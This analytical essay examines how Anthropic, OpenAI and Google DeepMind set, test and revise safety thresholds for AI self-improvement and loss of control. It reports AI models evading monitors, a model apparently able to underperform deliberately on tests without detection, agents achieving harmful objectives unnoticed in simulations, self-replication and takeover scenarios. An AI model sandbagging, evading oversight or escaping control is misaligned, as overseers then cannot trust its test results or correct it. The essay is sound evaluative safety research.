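9 × 9 = 81

so the yearly gain would be 81-fold. This is much more demanding than doubling what researchers produce. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but more code does not mean equally faster progress.

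In the July version, Anthropic also decided that steady or slowing overall progress does not cross the threshold, even if progress would be far slower without AI. Its reason was that the slowdown from other causes might go on cancelling out the help from AI. Suppose a company used to make a ninefold gain each year without AI's help. Good ideas then become harder to find, and without AI the yearly gain would fall to threefold. If AI doubles the pace of research, the company makes two threefold gains a year, which is ninefold again, and a chart of progress would show no change.

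The decision makes sense if the threshold is meant to catch the start of a runaway, as Anthropic describes it. It is less reassuring about loss of control, because people in the example may have handed over much of their research to AI, and with it some of their ability to notice faults. Progress could also speed up suddenly if the slowdown ended, perhaps because the company bought many more chips. Anthropic wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning that it is hard to turn into something people can check.

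The word "expect" lets Anthropic act before it sees the acceleration. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company determined that it had met the threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones. Capability forecasts have thus become part of the definition, which gives earlier warning than measurements would but is harder for outsiders to check.

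### OpenAI's fivefold speed-up

OpenAI has two thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI promises to halt further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards.

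The Critical level has two possible signs. The leading indicator, meant to appear early, is an AI agent that is superhuman as a research scientist. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and does so "sustainably for several months". OpenAI's example is an improvement equivalent to the step from its o1 model to its o3 model, made in four weeks, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 pace.

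*OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique posted online, calculates how much progress the lagging indicator would allow before it set off the alarm. If "several months" means six, then

6 months × 5 = 30 months

of progress at the 2024 pace would take place first. The critique rounds this up to about three years. In terms of OpenAI's own example, the company would go through six or seven generations of models while it waited.

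This calculation is generous because it assumes that progress jumps straight from the normal pace to five times that pace. If the pace instead rose steadily over a year, that year would add 36 months' worth of progress, and the alarm would come after five and a half years' worth of progress had taken place in 18 months.

OpenAI's requirement has a purpose, because progress is irregular and one fast month might come from a single lucky discovery. Whether six months is too long to wait depends on how far away the unrecoverable threshold is. The alarm might still come in time if the threshold is more than 30 months of ordinary progress beyond the point where the speed-up begins, but nobody knows whether it is that far away.

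The leading indicator should make the wait unnecessary, but according to the critique, an agent better than the best human researchers would also come too late, and OpenAI names no test for such an agent. OpenAI also doesn't define a generation's worth of improvement or explain how to compare one release with another. Another objection in the critique is that OpenAI certifies itself. Self-improvement was reportedly the only tracked category in OpenAI's published safety assessment of GPT-5.5 that had no outside evaluators.

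The critique suggests that even a fivefold speed-up might be lost in measurement error. It cites Epoch AI's estimate of how fast training algorithms improve, which has an uncertainty range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. The top of that range is about three times the bottom, so a twofold speed-up could easily go unnoticed, while a fivefold one would be harder to miss. This evidence is therefore a greater problem for Anthropic's threshold than for OpenAI's. A lower threshold gives a company earlier warning, but makes that warning harder to tell from noise. Some of the error would cancel out if researchers measured both periods in the same way, but many recent gains come from later stages of training, which researchers measure even less precisely.

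OpenAI's threshold has one advantage over Anthropic's because it compares progress with what actually happened in 2024, while Anthropic has to estimate what progress would have been without AI.

### Google DeepMind's levels and OpenAI's tiers

The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's framework also has two levels for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level if its use in AI development has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates. Google DeepMind gives no number for "substantially". A model reaches the automation level if it can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable cost. This cost condition is tighter than Anthropic's. If AI could do all of a company's research for three times what the staff cost, it would meet Anthropic's condition but probably not Google DeepMind's.

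Below these levels, Google DeepMind set a "tracked" level for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to get around basic oversight and work out what setting it is operating in. A model reaches this level when the company cannot rule out that, without further safeguards, the model would significantly undermine human control. This threshold is closer to the feared outcome than any threshold based on the pace of research, and it requires the company to show that a model is safe. But the company also decides what counts as ruling out the danger. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomes the tracked levels but objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little outside accountability.

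In May 2026, OpenAI published tiers for loss of control itself. They are part of its governance framework, which describes how its practices fit new laws in California and the EU (OpenAI, 2026). At tier 1, a model can reliably complete complex tasks but deceives people only in narrow situations where testers strongly prompt it to. At tier 2, it has about the same impact as a human expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even by people or programs that read its chain of thought. At tier 3, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out an escape from human control. OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement.

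The tiers combine skill with stealth, so it is unclear where a highly skilled model that hides nothing would belong. Part of Tier 3's definition is that monitoring fails, so a company could not confirm that a model had reached it just by watching the model. The company would have to run tests in which it told the model to hide something, then check whether monitors that did not know what to look for could find it.

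| Threshold | What counts as reaching it | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic: automated research** | Models could replace all research staff at up to five times the cost, or AI plausibly doubles the rate of progress | How fast progress would be without AI |
| **OpenAI: Critical self-improvement** | A superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time for several months | What a generation is, and how long to wait |
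| **Google DeepMind: acceleration** | AI has made progress substantially faster than historical rates | How much faster is "substantially" |
| **Google DeepMind: automation** | AI can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Whether AI could replace teams that still employ people |
| **Google DeepMind: stealth and situational awareness** | The company cannot rule out that the model would significantly undermine human control | What evidence would rule it out |
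| **OpenAI: loss of control, tier 3** | Better than leading experts, and able to evade monitoring | How to recognise what monitors miss |

OpenAI will set firm thresholds only for dangers that it can measure. Its *Preparedness Framework* lists five conditions for a tracked category, and one is that tests can closely track the potential for severe harm. Autonomous replication, long-range autonomy, sandbagging and the undermining of safeguards are only research categories and have no thresholds. It is reasonable not to publish a threshold that nobody can test, but this leaves many of the abilities most directly connected with loss of control without one.

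### Why the outcome is hard to test

Researchers cannot safely observe a real loss of control, so they can never check a pass mark by comparing models just above it with models just below it (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, 2026).

The outcomes a model can cause also depend on its environment. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,800 runs in which researchers varied the pressure on an agent to reach its goal, the strength of its constraints, and whether it had an opportunity to do something unsafe. Loss of control, defined as a visible effect outside the agent's task, occurred only when weakened constraints coincided with an opportunity, and it disappeared when the researchers restored the constraints. A safety threshold based only on the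 model's abilities would not have distinguished between these runs.

Thresholds based on the pace of research are also difficult to apply, because they depend on knowing how fast progress would be without AI. Frontier companies now use AI for much of their work, so none of them can show this. The last generations of models that people built largely unaided become a worse guide each year as research problems, budgets and chips change.

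Tests also become less informative as models approach a safety threshold. Failing a test can show that a model is below the threshold, but once models pass nearly all of the test, one slightly over the threshold scores much the same as one far beyond it. OpenAI notes that some of its evaluations can help show that a model has not reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has. Companies therefore have to rely more on judgement as models get closer to a threshold. Google DeepMind writes that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. Anthropic writes that it cannot yet give highly specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

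Stix and colleagues had similarly judged in 2025 that the science was not refined enough "to establish precise thresholds" for loss of control. Researchers did not agree on what each ability consists of, for instance whether autonomous replication is dangerous only if a system can copy itself. Stix and colleagues also noted that company thresholds for AI research were not framed in terms of loss of control, and that there was no agreed way to account for combinations of abilities. A model could be below every separate threshold and still be dangerous because of its combined abilities.

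### Scoring the companies' frameworks

Immature science doesn't explain all of the vagueness. Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, used 65 weighted criteria to compare the 12 companies' frameworks with practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 per cent.

Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept, stated as a probability and a severity. For example, a company might accept at most a one in 100,000 chance per year of an accident that kills over 1,000 people. The frameworks tended instead to use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Vague wording also matters legally, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework,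 and Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation.

Part of this is easy to fix. A company that adopted the best practices found among the 12 would score 54 per cent, three times the median. It would score 75 per cent on governance, which covers matters such as who makes decisions and who checks them, but only 39 per cent on analysing and evaluating risk. Even the best companies were weak at analysing and evaluating risk, as one would expect if the underlying science is missing. Connecting a tolerance of one in 100,000 with a pass mark requires knowing how likely a disaster is at each test score, and nobody knows this for loss of control.

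The scores measure whether a framework contains a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. They also involve subjective judgement and predate the 2026 versions of the frameworks.

### A fixed number: two working months

One reply is that a safety line can be useful without being accurate, provided that everyone can tell when a model has crossed it. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* proposes that companies halt when METR's time horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, passes two months, as measured by an independent body. The reasoning is that a good researcher without AI takes about two months to write a paper that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, would accept. The critique calls the number "somewhat arbitrary" but defends committing to something concrete in advance.

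Two working months are about 350 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours would have to double a little under four times to reach that, which would take about 13 months at the latest doubling rate. The best public models would therefore reach that level around the end of 2027, and a company's unreleased models might do so sooner. The critique expressed hope for roughly two years to prepare.

This line would be much harder to reinterpret than "substantially accelerating", but it would also be hard to measure. To time people on 20 tasks of that length, once each, METR would need 7,000 hours of skilled work, which is more than three years of full-time work for one person. The measure also works best on tasks with checkable answers, whereas a research paper depends on choosing a worthwhile question. A model could pass two months on software tasks while its research judgement remained poor, and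 the line would then halt development too early for its stated purpose. The line could also halt development too late, because the ability to write a conference paper doesn't show how close a model is to causing an irreversible loss of control. A swarm of models with shorter horizons might be able to cause one before any single model reached the line.

### Deriving conditions from behaviour

Huang and colleagues took a different approach in November 2026. They tried to work out which observable behaviours go together with loss of control, and whether these can predict it. They borrowed from criminology the idea that harmful conduct needs a motive, an ability and weak control. For AI they call the three factors misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They divided these into 13 aspects, such as self-preservation, hacking and deception, and measured them with 29 tasks.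 The overall score multiplies the three factors:

score = motive × capability × evasion

Multiplying the scores for motive, capability and evasion assumes that loss of control requires all three, so if any one is zero, the overall score is zero. A model that scores 0.8 on motive, 0.8 on capability and 0.1 on evasion gets 0.064 overall, and so does a model that scores 0.4 on each. But the first model could become far more dangerous if people simply monitored it less well. The overall score does not reveal this, so a regulator would need to see the three scores separately.

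To test the score, the team built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 versions of each, or 400 cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and another AI model monitoring it did not notice. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is perfect. Across individual models and scenarios, the correlation was 0.57. Capability alone did not explain the differences in failure rate. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro performed similarly on capability, but GPT-5.2 failed much less often.

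This is a real advance on counting warning signs one at a time, because the researchers checked their measure against something other than itself. But the correlation of 0.84 comes from only 13 models, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.54 to 0.95. The monitor was GPT-4.1, an older model, and a stronger one might have caught more. Some scenarios also pushed the models towards the harm. In one, the instructions told the agent to store malicious code in a hidden location, so a failure may partly reflect obedience. Huang and colleagues also built each scenario around aspects that the score already measures, which makes a match more likely.

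The score can help developers compare models and find out which factor to work on first, but it does not include a pass mark. To set one, Huang and colleagues would need to know which failure rate in their simulations corresponds to an irreversible loss of control in the real world, and they could not learn that from their 400 cases.

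## Judging whether a model has crossed the line

After a company sets a safety line and a pass mark, someone still has to decide which side of the line a particular model is on. Testers can show that a model is below the line, usually because it fails tasks easier than the dangerous one, or above it, because it can do the dangerous task or something very close to it. Increasingly they can do neither, because the model passes all the easier tasks and nobody has a convincing test of the dangerous one.

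### The zone of ambiguity

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a new model is above the line, and has an easy test that a model above the line would pass 99 per cent of the time. If models below the line pass 5 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the new model is above the line to 83 per cent, and a failure lowers it to 0.3 per cent.

A few years later, models below the line pass the same test 90 per cent of the time, so a pass now raises the chance that a model has crossed the line only from 20 to 22 per cent. A failure would still nearly rule that out, but models hardly ever fail, so the developer usually learns almost nothing from the test.

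Anthropic (2026) called this situation a "zone of ambiguity" when it announced version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Its models knew enough biology to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk of their helping someone make a weapon was low, but the test results weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either. To get better evidence, Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, conducted in a real laboratory. The results were also ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. At the pace METR measured in November 2026, time horizons roughly triple during a six-month study.

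When Anthropic could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards for the higher level anyway.

### Astra and the Critical level

OpenAI faced the same problem with hacking when safety experts argued that its models behind the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face were already "Critical". Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that a plain reading of the definition supported this, since the models had worked alone over a weekend and combined several zero-days (previously unknown flaws). But Johnson also saw room for dispute, because the definition requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the July attack may not have included the most severe kind, such as one that gives control of a computer's operating system. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's question about whether the models were Critical.

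The attack provided evidence that laboratory tests rarely do, because the target was a real company. But the agents had also used login details that people had left exposed, so their success does not show that they could break into many well-defended systems. The attack was not enough to show that the models had crossed the line, but it made that possibility much harder to rule out.

Two weeks later OpenAI had to judge Astra, a stronger model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and paused any internal work with it that did not yet meet the stricter controls. It also planned tests with government agencies and outside safety organisations.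 The same announcement confirmed that OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two July models, at the lower "High" level.

If OpenAI had applied the standard it used for Astra to the July models, it would have had to show that those models were not Critical, and the critics would not have had to prove that they were.

The company then looked for evidence to settle the question, and described it on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026). Astra scored 100 per cent on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks, but some of the answers might have been in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and used two zero-days in the process. In tests led by experts, it also found unknown flaws in a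 hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It combined them into attacks that ran commands on the host computer and gave an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and 25 days later it concluded that Astra was Critical. No earlier OpenAI model had received that rating, including the unreleased July model. OpenAI judged the new safeguards sufficient and released Astra on 3 September.

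An outside tester's results were less clear-cut. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws and could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but that the testers saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". This need not contradict OpenAI's findings, since the targets and tools may have differed. But the judgement depends heavily on what counts as hardened. OpenAI's published examples, a browser and an operating system, are also a small sample of the "many" critical systems in its definition. Given this doubt, the company seems to have chosen caution.

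### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating research. The model had already passed most of the company's tests of autonomy, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest possible answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. Anthropic followed up with the five people who at first gave other answers, and reported that they had either been forecasting something different or thought less of the model on reflection, though one of them never directly answered the question.

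METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found Anthropic's survey inadequate. Sixteen people who each saw a 1 per cent chance would have given the same answers as 16 who each saw a 49 per cent chance. Anthropic had followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk, which could have biased the results in one direction, although METR saw no sign of strong pressure. METR also doubted, because of its own experiments, that people accurately judge how much AI affects their work. Even a perfect survey on this question would have missed the danger that research could speed up dramatically without full automation, if AI carried out all the experiments while people chose the direction.

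METR nonetheless agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was very low. It relied on its own tests and on months of public use during which nobody had credibly reported that the model was automating a dangerous field. In a March review of the same model's potential for sabotage, METR (2026) was also reassured by several weeks of release without a major incident. Such evidence is reasonable to use after a release, but a company cannot have it when deciding whether to release a model. If the model were above the unrecoverable threshold, releasing it to collect the evidence could itself cause the disaster.

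Anthropic's next risk report, in August, claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this claim in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that it was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards or alignment training, called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Its reassurance is also temporary, because limited capability gives less protection with each new model.

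The August report also covered automated research, and on that topic METR had far more access to Anthropic's data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, which would mean that the company had failed to detect the crossing.

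That threshold is a doubled rate of progress, with AI plausibly responsible for much of the increase. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) reports that METR estimated capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Because that range extends both below and above 2, this evidence can't settle whether the threshold has been crossed.

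Ajeya Cotra, who did not take part in METR's study, thinks Anthropic has crossed the line. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra checks the estimate by calculating how much faster researchers would have to work. Part of the growth in capability comes from buying more chips, so algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast. If research depends equally on labour and on computing power for experiments, labour has to speed up by the square of that factor, or about four to nine times. Cotra raises this to about ten because new ideas get harder to find. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models speed up their work about 12 times, which is consistent with that figure.

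The match is less impressive than it looks, because Anthropic's own calculation in April implied that doubling progress would take a roughly 40-fold gain.

Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and determined later that month that it had. Outsiders cannot check the underlying evidence, because Anthropic blacked out most of what METR had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), to avoid helping other developers. Publishing it might not have settled the question, since METR writes that much of it had "multiple plausible interpretations" and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

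### Harder measurement at the frontier

In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues reported that the capabilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. One reason for the difficulty is that the tasks have become so long. In January, METR (2026) had timed humans on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. New tasks had narrowed METR's uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.5, but the top of the range was still 2.3 times the central estimate.

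Another reason is that testers know least about the work that is hardest to score. Newsroom America explains that companies have improved models most in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Choosing a new research direction is harder to score because it may take months to find out whether the choice was good. METR's November tests included more open-ended work, such as scoring philosophical arguments, at which models did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor welcomed the change but thought much more work was needed.

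Cotra (2026) complains in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether models might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but good scores can be misleading because it is hard to tell whether training has improved the model's conduct or only taught it to do well on those tests.

Bad results used to be more trustworthy, because a model that failed an easy task probably could not do a hard one. But this holds only if the model was trying. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform on tests without the company's monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed Astra to evade the monitors, and in other tests it respected safety restrictions better than its predecessor. Still, a developer that wants to use a future model's failures as evidence that it has not crossed the line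 will need some other way to show that those failures are genuine. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists a related limitation, that the company's models might have stronger hidden capabilities than it believes.

### False alarms and missed crossings

A company that has to act on such evidence can raise a false alarm by treating a model as above the line when it is below, or miss a crossing by treating it as below when it is above.

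The restrictions on Astra show the harm a false alarm would do. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged the restrictions would also stop some agencies and businesses from fixing their own weaknesses. The company warned that its monitoring might interrupt long-running tasks unrelated to hacking, and running the monitors takes a lot of computing power. If Astra had been below the line, users and OpenAI would have borne these burdens unnecessarily.

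If a model crosses the line and nobody notices, people train and use a dangerous model without the safeguards it needs. They may notice in time to add the safeguards, but they may not get the chance if the model is above the unrecoverable threshold.

Let p be the chance that the model is above the line, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a missed crossing. Adding safeguards has the lower expected cost when

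p > F / (F + M)

If the harm from a missed crossing (M) is 99 times the harm from a false alarm (F), the company should act whenever the chance of a crossing is above 1 per cent. A survey that records only "below 50 per cent" does not show whether the chance is that high. For a loss that people can never reverse, M might be thousands of times F, and the company should then act at an even smaller chance.

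The rule "treat it as crossed if you cannot rule it out" is a rough version of this calculation. It prevents most missed crossings, but the number of false alarms depends on how good the tests are. Suppose 100 models are assessed over several years and ten are above the line. Good tests might clear 60 of the 90 models below the line and wrongly clear one of the ten above it, which leaves 30 false alarms. Once nearly every model can do the test tasks, the tests might clear only five models, all below the line, which leaves 85 false alarms.

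| | Models treated as crossed | False alarms | Missed crossings | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good tests** | 39 | 30 | 1 | 23 per cent |
| **Tests that nearly every model passes** | 95 | 85 | 0 | 11 per cent |

In the second row, an alarm gives people almost no information, because one model in ten was above the line to begin with. A rule that always triggers is uninformative. Anthropic ran into this objection. It had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act as well, but found that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case".

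An alarm that always goes off can still protect people, just as a factory can require hard hats every day without knowing when something will fall. This works as long as the precautions are manageable. Anthropic found its safeguards against biological weapons manageable, but warned that those for more capable models might be impossible without help from governments and other companies. If a company cannot meet the requirements for going ahead, a rule that always triggers requires it to stop, and the company will be tempted to change the rule.

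A company can recover some of the lost information by continuing to test after the alarm. OpenAI did this with Astra, and the working attacks gave other people more specific evidence to examine than "cannot rule out". Testers can demonstrate a hacking ability on a browser in a laboratory, but they have no equivalent demonstration for an irreversible loss of control. If a safety line is drawn at that outcome, it could remain unclear whether a model has crossed it until it is too late to act.

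## Revising the line: which milestone has marked the danger, 1965 to 2026

A safety line needs to move if it turns out to be untestable or in the wrong place. People have been proposing and moving such lines since 1965. Until about 2022, theorists mostly moved them towards less capable AI, as they noticed how few abilities a dangerous system might need. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly moved theirs towards more capable AI.

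### From Good's machine to a list of red lines

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good put the turning point at an "ultraintelligent machine", which would far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* quotes Good's conclusion that people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

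Good's reasoning depends only on the machine's ability to design better machines. An AI system with that ability could start the same process even if it were mediocre at everything else, so later writers could set the line lower without giving up his argument.

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) describes "seed AI", a system that can understand and rewrite its own code. The milestone was open-ended self-improvement, the point at which each round of changes makes the system clever enough to find the next without human programmers. Yudkowsky thought a system might begin to outdo its programmers before it matched people overall. For example, compilers, which translate code into a form that machines can run, already beat people at most low-level programming because they are fast and don't get bored.

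Yudkowsky also considered human-level AI a poor milestone, because AI would stay at that level only if every route upwards happened to be blocked exactly there. But he offered no better estimate, writing that "we have no idea where the point of open-ended self-improvement is located". He and Soares wrote much the same about dangerous thresholds in 2025. In 2002, though, he was trying to reach the milestone, because he believed civilisation would benefit from minds above the human level.

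By about 2010, his institute was describing the same milestone as a danger. MIRI's *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warned that the first AI with humanlike ability at AI research might reach superintelligence faster than researchers and policymakers could develop safety measures. That milestone is close to the research-automation lines that companies adopted more than a decade later.

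The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* used the idea of a decisive strategic advantage to draw attention to what an AI could do to everyone else. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that would have given someone such an advantage in the year 1000 might not do so today.

Daniel Kokotajlo moved the line earlier again in 2020. In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, he argued that the date that matters is when people trying to reduce the risk lose most of their ability to do so, which might be years before an AI takes power. In one example, a superhuman AI is still confined, but other developers are about to build their own and there is no time to convince them of the danger. In another, AI is weak at everything except persuasion, and has made politics so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

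Critics objected that influence over the future declines gradually, so a single date is at best an approximation. Kokotajlo had allowed for this and suggested that the decline might already have begun. His point of no return is the most useful of these milestones for deciding when to act, but a developer could not find it by testing a model, because it depends mostly on what other people are still willing and able to do.

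Yudkowsky returned to the question in 2021, confident that an AI well above the level of the mathematician John von Neumann could improve itself to superintelligence. He added that the level needed should not be very far above human level and might be below it, since an AI could run fast, read its own code and experiment on copies of itself. He was sure only of the upper limit, and warned that his uncertainty about lower levels was not evidence that they were safe.

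Von Wendt's *Where are the red lines for AI?* (2022) tried to turn such ideas into something a law could prohibit. Von Wendt also placed the line below human level in most domains. An AI that was superhuman at strategy and persuasion might provoke a nuclear war, for example, even if it could not recognise an image. He listed seven properties that might make a system dangerous:

- a broad range of abilities
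- complexity
- opaqueness
- knowledge of the world
- strategic awareness, meaning that the system understands that it is part of the world it makes plans about
- a tendency to change over time, for instance by learning as it works
- computing power

He gave no threshold for any of them, and left open whether absolute thresholds exist.

Von Wendt deliberately left out internet access, arguing that a system that would be dangerous with it is dangerous without it, just as dynamite is dangerous with no match nearby. One commenter replied that AI, unlike dynamite, may become dangerous through training that connects it to the outside world. Another doubted that even human-level ability was enough to make an AI dangerous, because one that had learned to imitate skilled people might go on behaving like them. The dynamite argument is a good reason for caution when designing a system, but it applies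 equally to a model that runs ten data centres and one that runs 950.

### Replication loses its place

Anthropic published the first company framework in September 2023. It required stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), for a model that showed "early signs of autonomous self-replication ability", as quoted in *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would pause.

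Thirteen months later, Anthropic demoted replication to a "checkpoint". If a model reached it, Anthropic would test the model more thoroughly and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would no longer automatically have to apply them. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and that it now believed replication at the level it first considered did not call for ASL-3. It also added a threshold for AI that could significantly advance AI development, because such AI might bring new dangers faster than anyone could evaluate them.

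*Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a critical response posted online, complained that the company had substantially changed the threshold without explaining why. The complaint is partly fair, because Anthropic stated its new belief about replication but gave no analysis to support it. The post also objected that Anthropic no longer promised any particular action at the checkpoint. According to *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company aimed to be at or near the ASL-3 security standard by then, but did not make this a requirement. The critical post also noted that, apart from one remark in brackets about replication, the new policy left out models that might steal their own weights or scheme against their developers.

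OpenAI made a similar choice in April 2025, when it tracked AI self-improvement but made replication only a research category. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a tracked risk had to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. The announcement did not specify which condition replication failed to meet. Copies that nobody can remove would seem impossible to remedy, so the obstacle was probably measurement, since OpenAI was still developing threat models and tests for its research categories. Measurement was already improving, as the UK AI Security Institute published its RepliBench tests that month.

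### The research line and the move to arguments

Anthropic then revised its research-automation line four times in 16 months.

| Date | The line for automated AI research | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| **October 2024** | AI that can significantly advance AI development | Progress could outpace the evaluation of new risks |
| **March 2025** | Two lines: AI that fully automates an entry-level researcher's work, and AI that dramatically speeds up progress | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
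| **February 2026** | One line: AI that fits two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Part of a complete rewrite |
| **April 2026** | The same doubling, defined as faster growth in AI capabilities and not in researchers' output | Readers had found the wording ambiguous |
| **July 2026** | Steady or slowing progress no longer counts, however much AI contributes | The line is meant to catch the start of a runaway |

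Earlier versions of the policy had matched each level of capability with a list of required safeguards. In the February rewrite, Anthropic replaced these lists, which it now considered too rigid for future models, with a description of the argument a developer should be able to make about the risk. It had begun this change in 2024, when it stopped naming its tests in advance and instead required an argument that a model was far enough from each threshold. Fixed tests could miss new risks or be stricter than necessary, and the best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

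The new policy turned much of what Anthropic had promised to do by itself into recommendations for the whole industry, and dropped the company's commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), report two justifications. One is that if Anthropic stopped while less careful companies continued, those companies would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a line, which could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

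Williams and Freund at first disliked the rewrite but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and a footnote in the old policy had let the company lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They thought it better to be honest about this than to keep a promise the company would not honour. They also valued Anthropic's new risk reports, which cover some models that only its staff use, although the company still largely judges itself.

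Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), agrees that changing the policy openly is better than breaching it silently, but still considers the change a broken promise. Anthropic's staff had defended the old policy as a firm commitment, and one of them, Evan Hubinger, had told a critic that the conditions for a pause were "very clear". Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replied that companies know too little to choose binding commitments wisely. Oliver Habryka, a critic whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic was right to abandon an unworkable policy and that people should still hold it to account for having made the promise. That accountability matters to anyone who relies on the next line a company draws.

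### Telling learning from convenience

A company may move a line because it has learned that the line was in the wrong place, or because the line has become inconvenient. Outsiders can't see its motives, but they can check when it gave its reason and whether the new line is at a lower or higher capability level. The reason is more credible if the company gave it before a model approached the line, when it had little to gain from the change, or if the new line is at a lower capability level, which makes the company act sooner.

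The theorists' revisions do well on both counts, although moving a line cost them nothing.

The evidence is mixed on whether models were near the replication line when Anthropic demoted it in October 2024. Anthropic's autonomy tests used tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Five months after the demotion, the best model on METR's tasks had a time horizon of only about 50 minutes, so by that standard no model was near the line when Anthropic moved it. But the 2023 wording required only "early signs", and within two months of the demotion the Fudan team reported that two open-weight models could copy themselves when the files and the computer were ready for them. Anthropic also disclosed that it had replaced the autonomy tests named in its policy before updating the policy, because it thought the new tests were better.

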